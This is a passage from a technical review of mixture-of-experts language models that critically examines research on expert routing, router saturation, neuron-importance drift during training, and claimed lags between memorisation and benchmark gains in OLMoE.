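Groups of ten tokens formed from the blind part or the full state consist almost entirely of one repeated word. Groups formed from the visible part are much more varied, but average only 4.3 distinct words. Ten tokens picked at random from a web corpus would repeat far less, so word identity still strongly influences these groups.

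The visible part's advantage may also come partly from its small size. It has at most 32 dimensions in this model, and any summary that small loses detail about the exact word, which by itself would mix more words together. The interpretability check is some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because a group of unrelated words should fail it. However, at least 95 per cent of the groups passed for all three representations, so the check may not be very demanding.

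### Word identity and the geometry of hidden states

An older account ties routing to the token itself. Xue, Zheng and colleagues, who released the OpenMoE models in 2024, described their experts' specialisation as context-independent, meaning that a given token went to mostly the same experts wherever it appeared. They also found that routes settled early in training. On this account, a pathway would reflect the model's vocabulary more than its reasoning.

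Routing logs contain a lot of information about the words. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder on 100 million tokens to reconstruct text from expert selections alone. It recovered 91.2 per cent of the tokens in 32-token stretches of web text. The decoder processes a whole sequence at once, so it can use neighbouring words to fill gaps. The result is compatible with the multilingual groups, because a log of every active expert at every layer contains far more information than a record of only the top-ranked expert at nine middle layers.

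Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, argue that routing follows the geometry of hidden states, which depend on both the token and its context. Because a router is a linear map, nearby hidden states must get nearby scores. They prove an upper limit on the difference between two tokens' scores:

difference in scores ≤ (router alignment) × (distance between hidden states) + remainder

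The distance here includes only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and the alignment measures how strongly the router responds to those directions. The remainder is small when those directions account for most of the variation.

They checked the limit on 16 web texts at the middle layer of five models. Pairs of tokens with close hidden states had close scores, but pairs with distant hidden states sometimes had very different scores and sometimes nearly the same ones. This pattern supports the claim in the paper's abstract that similar hidden states are sufficient for similar expert use, but not its claim that they are necessary. The split into visible and blind parts explains why tokens with distant hidden states can have similar scores, since the hidden states can be far apart in directions that don't affect the scores.

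The same relation held for whole texts. Wang and colleagues compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts with more similar average hidden states used more similar experts. Texts from different collections had less similar hidden states, which explains why some experts appear to specialise in a subject.

Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, explain how training produces this geometry. When a token with hidden state x goes through expert i, the gradients of the next-token loss are

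router row i: γᵢ x

input row k of expert i: δᵢₖ x

where γᵢ and δᵢₖ are single numbers. Both updates point along x, and the rows of experts that didn't run get no update from that token. Over training, a router row and the input weights of its expert both become weighted sums of the same hidden states. If two tokens share an expert, then, both resemble the mixture of tokens that trained it.

They tested OLMoE and two other models on 1,000 Wikipedia titles and found, as expected, that an expert's neurons responded more strongly when its router score was higher. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model that replaced each expert's learned router row with a running average of the hidden states sent to that expert. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose only from 15.01 to 15.40 on the training data. Resemblance to an expert's past inputs therefore seems to account for much of what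 a router learns, though less for rare words, where the running average did worst.

The load-balancing penalty makes the router rows more similar, because it adds an update along x to every row, including those of experts that didn't run. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models from the same starting point, one with the penalty and one without. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.57 to 0.63 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. The model with the penalty also had a second, smaller penalty on the size of the scores, so load balancing may not account for the whole difference. A component that all the rows share adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. In a model trained with the load-balancing penalty, as OLMoE was, the choice of expert therefore depends on how a token differs from the average token.

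The geometric account is largely compatible with the others. It follows almost directly from the router's design, and it doesn't explain why two hidden states are close. Sharing a word, a grammatical role or a topic can each make them so. Wang and colleagues expect the word to dominate in early layers and context to matter more in deeper ones.

### The same word in different contexts

To separate the effect of a word from that of its context, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B the word "apple" in an everyday setting and in a piece of code. The two occurrences activated mostly the same experts in the first layer, and the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar pattern with a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. They suspect that OpenMoE's contrary result came from insufficient training, but they didn't test this.

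Ye and colleagues did the same for the colon, plotting 500 of its paths through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. The colon marked a type in program code, introduced a list or explanation, or separated hours from minutes. The paths for each use formed a visibly different bundle, which would not happen if a path depended only on which token was being processed.

The colon example doesn't establish whether grammatical function caused the paths to differ. Other language models wrote the sentences, and each of the three uses appeared in a different kind of text: code, formal notices, and schedules or server logs. The surrounding words and layout therefore varied along with the colon's role. A better test would put one role in several formats, such as a colon that introduces a list in a code comment. The comparison is also visual and doesn't measure how well the paths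 separate the uses.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report that the experts used for the word "bank" differed by 86 per cent between "muddy river bank" and "The central bank". Their model is unusual. An ordinary router works on the full hidden state and chooses once per layer. Theirs reduces the hidden state to 64 dimensions, scales it to unit length, and picks the 4 experts, out of 1,024, whose stored positions have the highest cosine similarity to the result. The layer repeats this three times, updating the hidden state in between. Each expert responds to a single direction and writes along a single direction, whereas an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons. The model has about 80 million parameters, and they trained it only on Wikipedia text.

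The 86 per cent figure also rests on very few experts. The reported Jaccard similarities are 14.3 per cent for each of the first two choices and 33.3 per cent for the third. With four experts per context, 14.3 per cent is 1/7, so the two contexts shared one expert, and 33.3 per cent is 2/6, so they shared two. One more match would have raised the first figure from 14 to 33 per cent. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that routing is genuinely semantic after testing a single pair of phrases. To support that conclusion, they would need a pair in which "bank" has the same meaning but different neighbours, such as "muddy river bank" and "steep canal bank". If routing diverged as much for that pair, the neighbouring words would explain the result better than the sense of "bank".

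Ternovtsii and Bilak controlled more carefully for word frequency. Function words such as "the" and "of" are also the most common words, so a router that separates them from nouns might only be responding to frequency. They compared function words with the 50 most frequent content words and with rarer ones. In all eight layers, routing separated function words from content words better than it separated frequent words from rare ones. But "the" is a function word wherever it occurs, so the test can't show whether the router responds to grammar or to a fixed list of words.

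Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ran the broadest control for vocabulary, although they compared sets of important neurons inside the experts rather than pathways. They restricted the comparison to the 6 to 11 tokens that occurred in all their text groups, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. In OLMoE, this doubled the overlap between different groups, from 24 to 48 per cent. Overlap within a group also rose, from 74 to 86 per cent, so about three-quarters of the gap between the two measures remained. Shared vocabulary therefore accounted for a good part of the overlap between subjects, but the same few words still engaged different neurons in different kinds of text.

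### What a shared pathway between two texts supports

Texts differ in format as well as subject, and format can have a large effect on which neurons a model uses. Zhou and colleagues found that OLMoE's neuron sets for multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same subject overlapped by only 44 per cent, compared with 70 per cent or more within one format.

Wang and colleagues found something similar with experts. They took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition problems in mathematics and logged how three MoE models routed them. For each solution they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80 per cent of the routing. The lists for two models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60 per cent, no more than the lists for one model's solutions to different problems. One model's repeated solutions to the same problem overlapped much more. A change of author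 therefore shifted the routing about as far as a change of problem. (The 60 per cent itself says little about sharing. With perfectly even use, each list would hold 80 per cent of the experts, and two random lists would overlap by 67 per cent.)

Formatting can hide a difference in subject. In the deeper layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the fixed opening of the model's replies, which the final layers are already preparing at that point. The similarity shrank when they removed the chat template, the standard markup around a user's message.

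A shared top-ranked expert in one layer is weak evidence of more than a broad resemblance between two tokens. A shared path across many middle layers is better evidence that they have a similar meaning or role, especially when they are different words in different languages. A shared path in the first layers may only reflect that the tokens are the same word.

A shared sample pathway is harder to interpret because it averages over all the tokens of a text. In the Wikipedia corpus that Ternovtsii and Bilak used, function words make up about a quarter of the tokens. Two pages on organic chemistry also share technical terms, abbreviations and page layout. Their sample pathways would probably be close even if the model's routing depended only on each token's identity.

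Li and colleagues follow the same texts through training, which removes only part of this problem, because the routers' sensitivity to the words can still change. If routers come to sort words more consistently, the pathways of texts with a shared vocabulary will converge, even if the model has learned no general method for solving chemistry problems. Controls for vocabulary and format are therefore needed at every checkpoint.

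One such control compares routing only at tokens that occur in both texts. Another shuffles the word order of each text, which keeps its vocabulary but destroys its meaning. If the shuffled texts converge as much as the originals, vocabulary is enough to explain the convergence. Researchers would need to normalise the distances, because Wang and colleagues found that routers spread their weight more evenly over shuffled text, which would lengthen the sample pathways. To test the effect of format, researchers could compare texts on one subject in different layouts, or translations of the same text.

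If a match passes these controls, shared meaning or subject is the likely reason for it, but the two texts may still not share computation. An expert also processes the blind part of each hidden state, and two texts can depend on different neurons within the same expert. Interventions provide stronger evidence of shared computation. When Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked one expert they had labelled geographic, the probability of geographic words fell by 23 per cent on relevant prompts, while blocking a random expert changed nothing. In an ordinary MoE model, the corresponding test would disable an expert that two texts share and check whether the same kind of prediction fails in both.

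## How routing and neuron use change during training

Most of the evidence on what pathways encode comes from finished models. But routing shifts during training for any text, memorised or not, so a claim about how pathways change after memorisation has to account for that shift. Router logs from successive checkpoints show how large it is. Measurements of the neurons inside the experts show that much can also change there without appearing in the logs.

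### Router saturation

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced router saturation to find out how early OLMoE's routers reach their final choices. It is the share of a token's experts at one checkpoint that also process the same token at the end of training, averaged over many tokens. Kang, Yu and Xiong (2025), in *FLAME-MoE*, use the same measure, which for a given layer amounts to

saturation(t) = average over tokens x of |Aₜ(x) ∩ A_T(x)| / k

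Here Aₜ(x) is the set of the k highest-scoring experts for token x at checkpoint t, and T is the final checkpoint. If a token's eight experts at an early checkpoint include five of its final eight, the token contributes 5/8, or 62.5 per cent. Two random sets of 8 experts out of 64 share one expert on average, so the overlap expected by chance is 12.5 per cent.

Muennighoff and colleagues measured saturation on a sample of web text after 1, 10, 20 and 40 per cent of pre-training. Saturation is the share of a token's experts that match those the final model chooses. In the most settled layers, it was about 60 per cent after 1 per cent of pre-training (about 51 billion tokens) and about 80 per cent after 40 per cent (about 2 trillion tokens). They conclude that routing settles early, and add that after 1 per cent of training the model already uses the same eight experts as it will at the end.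 The second claim overstates the result, because even in the most settled layers, fewer than five of a token's eight experts on average matched the final ones at that point.

In OLMoE, the top-ranked expert took longer to settle than the full set of eight. This may be partly because two experts with nearly equal weights can trade places at the top without either leaving the set. Token paths record only the top-ranked expert, so they kept changing for longer than the sets did.

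A rising saturation curve doesn't by itself show that routing is settling, because the curve must reach 100 per cent at the end, where the final checkpoint is compared with itself. If tokens swapped experts at a constant rate throughout training, each time for a random expert, later checkpoints would still resemble the final one more closely because less time remained for swaps. If this process gave an overlap of 80 per cent at 40 per cent of training, it would give about 70 per cent at 1 per cent of training. OLMoE's overlap at that point was about 60 per cent, so its routing did change faster early on. If both peak figures come from the same layer, the rate between 1 and 40 per cent of training was only about twice the rate afterwards. The fastest settling, from somewhere near chance to 60 per cent, must have happened before the first measurement. Comparing checkpoints a fixed number of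 steps apart would show the slowdown more directly.

Routing settled sooner in later layers, and much more slowly in the first layer than in any other. Muennighoff and colleagues connect this with the design of DeepSeekMoE, whose developers left the first layer dense because the load across its experts was slow to balance. If tokens in that layer keep changing experts, one expert may suddenly receive far more tokens than the rest.

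The first layer's routing settles last in OLMoE, which does not fit well with one explanation of early settling. Muennighoff and colleagues note that their finding agrees with the early settling in OpenMoE, whose developers described its routing as depending mostly on the token itself. A vocabulary doesn't change during training, so a router that sorts by word has a fixed target and could plausibly learn it fast. But the first layer should then settle first, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that the word matters most there. OLMoE's later layers do specialise more strongly by vocabulary, but they follow the token the model is about to predict more than the one it has just read.

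### Specialisation and co-activation in FLAME-MoE

FLAME-MoE is a family of seven open models that Kang, Yu and Xiong trained to study such questions at several sizes. The largest has 10.3 billion parameters, with 1.7 billion active. Each MoE layer activates 8 of 64 experts per token, as in OLMoE, but two of the eight are shared experts that process every token. In the largest model, most layers passed 70 per cent saturation by halfway through training. Deeper layers again settled faster, and the early layers of larger models settled more slowly than those of smaller ones.

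The results agree with OLMoE's less closely than they appear to, because the runs differ so much in length. The largest FLAME-MoE model trained on 23.1 billion tokens, less than half of the first 1 per cent of OLMoE's run. It passed 70 per cent saturation after about 12 billion tokens, whereas OLMoE had reached at most 60 per cent after 51 billion. If routing settled after a fixed amount of text, OLMoE would have been ahead. Saturation measures how close a model's routing is to its routing at the end of its own run, and in a short run there is less time for routing to change. Kang and colleagues also cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a tenth of its peak over the last 10 per cent of steps. That slows changes to every parameter, so some of the late settling would happen whatever the model had learned.

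Kang and colleagues found that saturation in FLAME-MoE was higher when they counted fewer of each token's top experts, the reverse of OLMoE's pattern. Chance can't explain this, because random overlap is higher for larger sets, and two random top choices agree only 1 time in 64. Whether a token's top expert settles before or after the others therefore seems to depend on the model or the length of the run.

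Saturation shows whether a token keeps its experts, but not whether experts become more selective. For that, Kang and colleagues used a specialisation score:

specialisation of expert e for token t = (occurrences of t that activate e) / (all occurrences of t)

In the finished OLMoE, one expert in a middle layer was the top choice for 95 per cent of occurrences of "Iraq" and 92 per cent of "Iran". Kang and colleagues took the two highest-scoring tokens for each expert in the last layer of their finished model and calculated those tokens' scores at earlier checkpoints. Most of the scores rose during training, though some fluctuated.

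Choosing tokens by their final scores biases this comparison. If scores drifted up and down at random, the tokens with the highest final scores would mostly have had lower scores earlier, so their curves would rise too. A useful check would be to choose the top tokens at an early checkpoint and track their scores forward. If those scores fell as fast as the scores of the final top tokens rose, experts would be exchanging specialities without becoming more specialised overall. Averaging each expert's highest score at every checkpoint would also avoid the bias.

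The evidence on co-activation doesn't have this bias. The co-activation score from expert i to expert j is the share of expert i's tokens that also activate expert j. If the router chose the two experts independently, the score would be about 0.1. In layer 18, the last layer of the largest model, the highest score for any pair rose from 0.51 after a tenth of training to 0.70 at the end. The highest scores at the end were lower in earlier layers, at 0.50 in layer 12 and just under 0.4 in layers 2 and 6. Most pairs had low scores throughout, and each maximum describes only one pair out of several thousand.

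Some experts increasingly run together, so a pathway that lists them contains less information than its length suggests. For example, if expert 5 runs on 70 per cent of the tokens that use expert 12, two texts that share this pair would count as sharing two experts, even though the pair acts as one larger expert for many tokens.

### Experts that act in sequence

In OLMoE and FLAME-MoE, the experts in a layer work in parallel, and none of them receives another's output until the next layer. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Experts*, built a model whose experts act in sequence within a layer. A first router picks four experts and the layer adds their output to the token's state. A second router then examines the updated state and picks four more from the same pool:

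x₁ = x + Σ g₁ᵢ Fᵢ(x)

x₂ = x₁ + Σ g₂ᵢ Fᵢ(x₁)

where g₁ᵢ and g₂ᵢ are the weights that the two routers give expert i, and Fᵢ is that expert. The test model was small, with four layers and 544 million parameters. On mathematical text its validation loss was 1.12, compared with 1.20 for an ordinary MoE model that ran eight experts at once. When the researchers forced both steps to use the same experts with the same weights, the loss stalled at around 1.5, worse than the ordinary model.

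The second choice of experts evidently has to depend on the first experts' output. A change inside an expert can therefore affect routing, because a different output can change which experts the next router selects. In the finished mathematics model, some pairings of first-step and second-step experts were much more common than others in all four layers. These transitions link two choices from one pool within a layer, whereas OLMoE's link the separate pools of neighbouring layers, so the two are not directly comparable.

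### The importance of single neurons

An expert is itself a network, with 1,024 neurons in OLMoE's case. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, and contributes that multiple of a fixed output vector to the expert's result. Zhou and colleagues measure the importance of neuron i in expert e for a collection of texts D as

I = √( Σ [pₑ(t) aᵢ(t)]² ) × ‖wᵢ‖, summed over all tokens t in D

Here pₑ(t) is the routing weight of the expert for token t, or zero if the expert doesn't run, aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its output vector. Suppose a neuron has an output vector of length 2, and D contains three tokens. On the first, a routing weight of 0.3 and an activation of 2 give 0.6. The second token goes to other experts and gives 0. On the third, a routing weight of 0.2 and an activation of 4 give 0.8. The neuron's importance is √(0.36 + 0 + 0.64) × 2 = 2. The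 score reflects the size of a neuron's contributions, so a neuron can score highly even if other neurons cancel its effect.

Zhou and colleagues applied the measure to six finished models and nine groups of text, such as code, medical questions and Chinese prose. For each group, they selected the top 6.25 per cent of neurons in every layer twice, using a different set of 64 documents each time. The two sets of neurons from the same group overlapped by 58 to 74 per cent, depending on the model. Sets from different groups overlapped by 15 to 24 per cent, and random sets would overlap by about 6 per cent.

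Routing alone would produce some of this pattern, because important neurons cluster in a minority of experts, and two sets from the same experts will share some neurons by chance. So Zhou and colleagues calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed its actual number of neurons, chosen at random. The same-domain overlap exceeded this baseline by 22 to 40 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Texts from the same domain therefore tend to use the same neurons within an expert, as well as the same experts.

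Disabling the top-scoring 10 per cent of neurons for code reduced scores on two programming benchmarks to at most 0.4 per cent in all six models, while disabling a random 10 per cent lowered scores by no more than about 16 points on any of the nine tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested each altered model only on tasks from the matching domain, and they did not exclude neurons that were important in several domains. The experiment therefore shows that the models need these neurons for code, but not that the neurons are specific to code. For that, disabling them would have to leave performance in mathematics or medicine largely intact.

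### Rankings that drift

Zhou and colleagues tracked these neurons during training by running the same texts through 34 OLMoE checkpoints, from about 20 billion tokens to the end of pre-training, and seven OpenMoE checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ranked all the neurons in a layer by importance for a given domain and ranked the experts by the summed importance of their neurons. They then compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

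| Correlation | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring checkpoints: neuron importance | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Neighbouring checkpoints: expert importance | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| First to last: neuron importance | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| First to last: expert importance | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| First to last: number of tokens each expert processes | 0.54 | 0.19 |

(The values for neighbouring checkpoints are medians over domains, layers and intervals; the others are means over domains and layers.)

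Zhou and colleagues emphasise the first two rows and conclude from them that neurons keep reorganising while experts look stable. In OLMoE, the expert ranking was more stable than the neuron ranking in 99 per cent of comparisons. But some gap is expected, because adding up 1,024 neurons averages out their individual fluctuations, and a ranking of 64 totals is less easily disturbed than a ranking of 65,536 closely spaced values.

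The difference between experts and neurons is smaller over the whole run. OLMoE's expert ranking at 20 billion tokens had a correlation of 0.43 with the final ranking, only slightly higher than the 0.34 for neurons. If the changes in successive intervals were independent, the correlations would roughly multiply. Over OLMoE's 33 intervals, 0.94 per interval would compound to about 0.13 for neurons, and 0.99 to about 0.7 for experts. The actual figures are much closer together, which suggests that many of the neuron changes later reverse, while the small expert changes add up. A few large changes early in training could also have lowered the expert figure, since the per-interval correlation is a median and wouldn't show them. In either case, the experts look settled mainly because the comparison is between successive checkpoints.

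OpenMoE's last figure, 0.19, and the reports that its routing settled early concern different things, although they seem to conflict. The figure is based on experts' ranks by total traffic, and a few tokens can reorder experts with similar totals. But it does mean that early settling can't be assumed for every measure of routing, even in the model that prompted the idea.

Neuron importance depends on routing weights, so changes in the neuron ranking might simply reflect changes in routing. To find cases that rule this out, Zhou and colleagues looked for combinations of domain, layer and interval in which at most 5 per cent of the traffic shifted between experts but the neuron correlation was still below 0.90. They found 240 in OLMoE, about 4 per cent of all comparisons, and 209 of these met both conditions again on a separate set of texts. Among the largest 1 per cent of changes in a neuron's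 share of importance, 89 per cent went in the same direction on the second set, so the changes were not just noise.

These cases show that neuron importance can change while traffic is stable, but individual tokens may still have changed experts. If two equally busy experts swapped all their tokens, the traffic figures would stay the same. Measuring the overlap of each token's experts across the same intervals would show whether tokens kept their routes.

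Zhou and colleagues also split each change into a part that shifts importance between experts and a part that redistributes it within them. Suppose one expert has two neurons with 0.4 and 0.1 of the total importance, and another has two with 0.3 and 0.2. If the first expert's shares become 0.1 and 0.4, each expert still has half of the total, so the change is entirely within an expert. In all 240 OLMoE cases, the change within experts was the larger part, typically about 78 per cent of the two combined. This was likely because the cases were selected for stable traffic between experts. Instella, another open MoE model, provides better evidence because they applied no such filter to it. Between its successive releases, the change within experts was larger in at least 86 per cent of cases.

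### A stable degree of specialisation

The ranking of neurons changed greatly during training, but the degree of specialisation hardly did. At OLMoE's first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, important-neuron sets from the same domain overlapped by 71 per cent and sets from different domains by 21 per cent. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pre-training. The neurons that mattered most for medical text were often different at the start and end of pre-training, but at both times they were about equally distinct from those for other domains.

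This separation appears within the first 0.4 per cent of training, or 20 billion tokens, and learning may not be responsible for all of it. Medical text and program code contain different tokens, which enter the network as different vectors and would activate partly different neurons even in a network with random parameters. Restricting the comparison to tokens that occur in every domain left about three-quarters of the gap in the fully trained OLMoE, but the proportion could be different at 20 billion tokens. Testing an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the gap exists before any learning.

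In OpenMoE, the gap stayed between 30 and 35 points from 200 billion to 1.1 trillion training tokens. Over the same period, the share of domain-exclusive neurons that were in experts with a disproportionate number of them rose from 49 to 63 per cent. The experts therefore became more closely aligned with domains even though the gap was steady. In OLMoE, the corresponding share stayed between 67 and 73 per cent.

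After pre-training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions and answers, and then preference tuning, which favours answers that people or other models rate more highly. The neuron correlation across supervised fine-tuning was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. From then on, typical correlations between releases were above 0.997. Zhou and colleagues conclude that preference tuning largely preserves the structure already in place.

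Comparing fine-tuning with pre-training is complicated because fine-tuning normally uses far less text than the 150 billion or so tokens that separated neighbouring OLMoE checkpoints, on average, in the study. A high correlation after preference tuning may therefore mean only that the parameters didn't move far. Instella's routing also changed more during supervised fine-tuning than its neuron totals did. The correlation was 0.79 for the number of tokens per expert and 0.91 for summed importance. The pattern of stable experts and changing neurons fits neighbouring pre-training checkpoints better than it fits fine-tuning.

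### What parameter changes can show

Another way to look for settling is to compare the parameters themselves, for example to see whether routers stop changing before experts do. The usual measure is the relative change between two checkpoints,

relative change = ‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ / ‖θ₁‖

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters at the two checkpoints and the double bars stand for the norm, or length, of a vector. It differs from the change in the norm. If two parameters go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the norm is 5 both times, so its change is zero, although the relative change is 0.28. A constant norm therefore doesn't show that the parameters have stopped moving.

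Even the relative change in parameters is a poor predictor of how much behaviour changes. Doubling every number in a router's matrix gives a relative change of 1, but every token keeps the same top eight experts. A much smaller change can reroute many tokens if it alters which of two experts with nearly equal scores ranks higher. An expert's parameters can also change substantially without affecting its output. In OLMoE, a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which is proportional to a row of weights, so doubling that row and halving the neuron's output vector leaves the expert's output unchanged.

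Comparisons between types of parameter are harder still. In each OLMoE layer, the router has 131,072 parameters and the experts have about 403 million, and a relative change of 10 per cent may affect the two differently. The load-balancing penalty can also keep a router's parameters changing. Tracking parameters can show which parts of a model are still changing and roughly when they slow down. To find out whether the changes matter, a researcher could put the router from one checkpoint into the model from another and measure the effect on loss and routing.

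### How settled routes can hide changing computation

A router log records which eight experts score highest for each token. If the same eight stay highest, the log doesn't change, even if the scores or the experts themselves do. For example, an expert with two neurons might process a token with a routing weight of 0.5. If the neurons contribute (2, 0) and (0, 0.4) at one checkpoint, the layer receives (1, 0.2). If they contribute (0.4, 0) and (0, 2) at a later checkpoint, the layer receives (0.2, 1), even though the token still goes to the same expert with the same weight.

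An expert's neurons can change while its router row continues to favour the same tokens. In the gradients that Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva derived, each neuron has its own coefficient, so the same tokens can strengthen one neuron and weaken another. The resulting change in the expert's output need not affect the next router either, if it falls in the router-blind part of the token's state, although later layers may make some of it visible to later routers.

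Pathway distance can therefore stay the same while shared computation grows. For example, two chemistry texts might use the same experts at two checkpoints but rely on more of the same neurons at the later one.

The early saturation of routing does not rule out the convergence of pathways that Li and colleagues report after memorisation. At 40 per cent of OLMoE's training, about a fifth of a token's experts still differed from the final ones, even in the most settled layers. The average pathway distance over all domains changed by only about 6 per cent during the whole run, and ordinary drift in routing could produce a change that small. To separate the effect of memorisation from this drift, a study would need to compare memorised texts with similar texts that the model had not yet memorised, over the same checkpoints.

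## When samples are memorised and when benchmark accuracy follows

Li and colleagues interpret the change in OLMoE's pathways as a move from memorising to generalising. For that to be right, OLMoE's benchmark accuracy must keep improving well after its loss on related training texts has levelled off. They report such delays and call them "local grokking", because the time of memorisation and the length of the delay vary between groups of texts.

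### Dating memorisation

Under the criterion for low-loss memorisation, a text's date is the first checkpoint from which its loss stays below ε and within δ of its final value. Suppose ε is 1.8 and a text has these losses:

| Step (thousands) | 5 | 125 | 245 | 370 | 490 | 615 | 735 | 855 | 980 | 1,100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.40 | 1.72 | 1.65 | 1.63 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.57 |

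The loss is below ε from step 125,000. But with δ at 0.05, the value Li and colleagues use, the loss must also be no higher than 1.62, so the text's date is step 490,000. The date would be step 615,000 with δ at 0.03, and step 245,000 with δ at 0.10. If the related benchmark answers became stable at step 615,000, the lag would be 0 steps with δ at 0.03, 125,000 with δ at 0.05, and 370,000 with δ at 0.10.

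The criterion is also easier to meet late in training. A text dated 5,000 has to satisfy it at all ten checkpoints, while one dated 980,000 has to satisfy it at only two. At the last checkpoint the stability condition always holds, because it compares the final loss with itself.

Li and colleagues set ε so that 20 to 25 per cent of the texts in each domain count as memorised, which makes the total number of memorised texts similar in every domain. They report that benchmark performance jumps only after many more texts have been memorised in mathematics and code than in common sense and chemistry. The use of a different threshold in each domain undermines this comparison, because the number of texts counted as memorised at any step depends on the threshold.

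None of the samples here is close to being memorised verbatim. At a loss of 2.0 per token, the loosest threshold in the chemistry robustness check, the chance of sampling 20 tokens of a text word for word is e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 in 10¹⁸.

### Scoring the benchmarks

The benchmarks were DART-Math problems for mathematics, HumanEval+ for code, CommonsenseQA for common sense and MMLU's college chemistry questions. For the short fine-tuning before each test, Li and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. They made three passes over a set of example instructions and answers. They added matrices only to the attention layers, so the fine-tuning did not change the parameters of the experts or routers.

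Li and colleagues also tried to remove test items that OLMoE might have seen in pre-training. They dropped the 10 per cent with the highest scores on Min-K%++, which uses how predictable a model finds a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. This is a cautious step, but the cut-off doesn't depend on how many items leaked. It may also remove easy items that hadn't leaked, which a model would tend to get right early.

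Next they dated each test item by the earliest checkpoint from which its answers were consistently correct, with a mean accuracy above 0.8 and at most one later error. Items with the same date formed a test group, just as texts with the same memorisation date formed a training group. To pair training groups with test groups, they converted every text and test item into a vector with a small sentence-embedding model and averaged the cosine similarity between each training group and each test group. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

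They publish four pairs, all from mathematics. The second column below is calculated from the size of OLMoE's training steps and corpus.

| Training texts memorised at step | Share of corpus trained on by then | Matched test items stable from step | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 13% | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 25% | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 38% | 855,000 | 485,000 |

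Li and colleagues conclude from these pairs and the whole-domain curves that different texts are memorised at different times, that benchmark gains follow with a lag, and that the lag is longer for texts memorised later, which they take to be harder. They add that OLMoE shows no global grokking, in which the model would fit most training data at about the same time and later improve on most test items together.

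### A lag that the grouping could produce

The jump in each test group's accuracy follows from the way the groups were formed. If each item gets a single right-or-wrong score at each checkpoint, an item dated 615,000 must have been answered wrongly at the previous checkpoint, 490,000, because a correct answer there would have given it the earlier date. A group of such items therefore scores zero at the checkpoint before its date and close to 100 per cent afterwards. The training group's flat loss also follows from how the group was formed, since it includes only texts whose loss stays within 0.05 of its final value. Any pair in which the test group has the later date would therefore show training loss levelling off before test accuracy jumps.

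Some of the leaps could be luck. Suppose a model always has a 50 per cent chance of solving a certain kind of problem. About 5 per cent of these problems would still be dated to step 855,000, because the model happened to fail at step 735,000 and succeed at the last three checkpoints. Plotted as a group, they would appear to show a sudden gain. A researcher could guard against this by collecting two independent answers per item at each checkpoint, using one set to date the items and plotting the other.

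Any evidence of a delay must therefore come from how training groups are paired with test groups, and the published lags are about as long as random pairing would produce. The ten checkpoints average about step 552,000, and the four training groups about step 186,000. Random pairing would therefore give an expected lag of about 366,000 steps, and the four published lags average 335,000. Early training groups have most of the run ahead of them, so almost any test group will come later. Li and colleagues say they focused on early groups because these leave more checkpoints to study, which is sensible, but this choice favours positive lags.

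The paper's domain plots show nine training groups, dated from step 5,000 to step 980,000. If the test items also formed one group for each of these dates, one-to-one matching would make the nine lags add up to zero, because each date would appear once on each side. The four published lags add up to 1,340,000 steps, so the other five would average about −268,000. In those five pairs, the benchmark answers would, on average, have become stable well before the matching texts counted as memorised. Some test groups may be empty, which would change the total. Publishing every pair in every domain would show whether these negative lags exist.

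The order of the pairs is better evidence. The later a training group was memorised, the later its matched test group became stable, and matching the four groups at random would produce that order only 1 time in 24. This suggests that the embeddings do pair easy texts with easy problems. The increase in the lag is less certain, because the checkpoints are about 120,000 steps apart. The true lag for the first pair could be between nearly zero and 125,000 steps. The ranges for the other three pairs overlap, at roughly 245,000–485,000, 245,000–490,000 and 365,000–610,000 steps.

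The comparison with the original grokking experiments has another weakness. In the runs by Power and colleagues, the network answered nearly all its training equations correctly before it began to generalise, so it had little left to learn from its training errors. In OLMoE, the flat loss curves come from a selected 20 to 25 per cent of the sampled texts. The other texts had a higher loss or a loss that was still changing. OLMoE could have improved at mathematics because it was still learning from those texts, in which case its generalisation was not delayed.

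A more direct test would be to choose a set of related benchmark problems in advance, keep all of them, and plot the average score or the probability of the correct answer at every checkpoint. The same plot would show the average loss on all the related training texts, including those that never met the criterion. A lag between the two curves couldn't then come from how the items were selected.

### Texts that count as memorised before training reaches them

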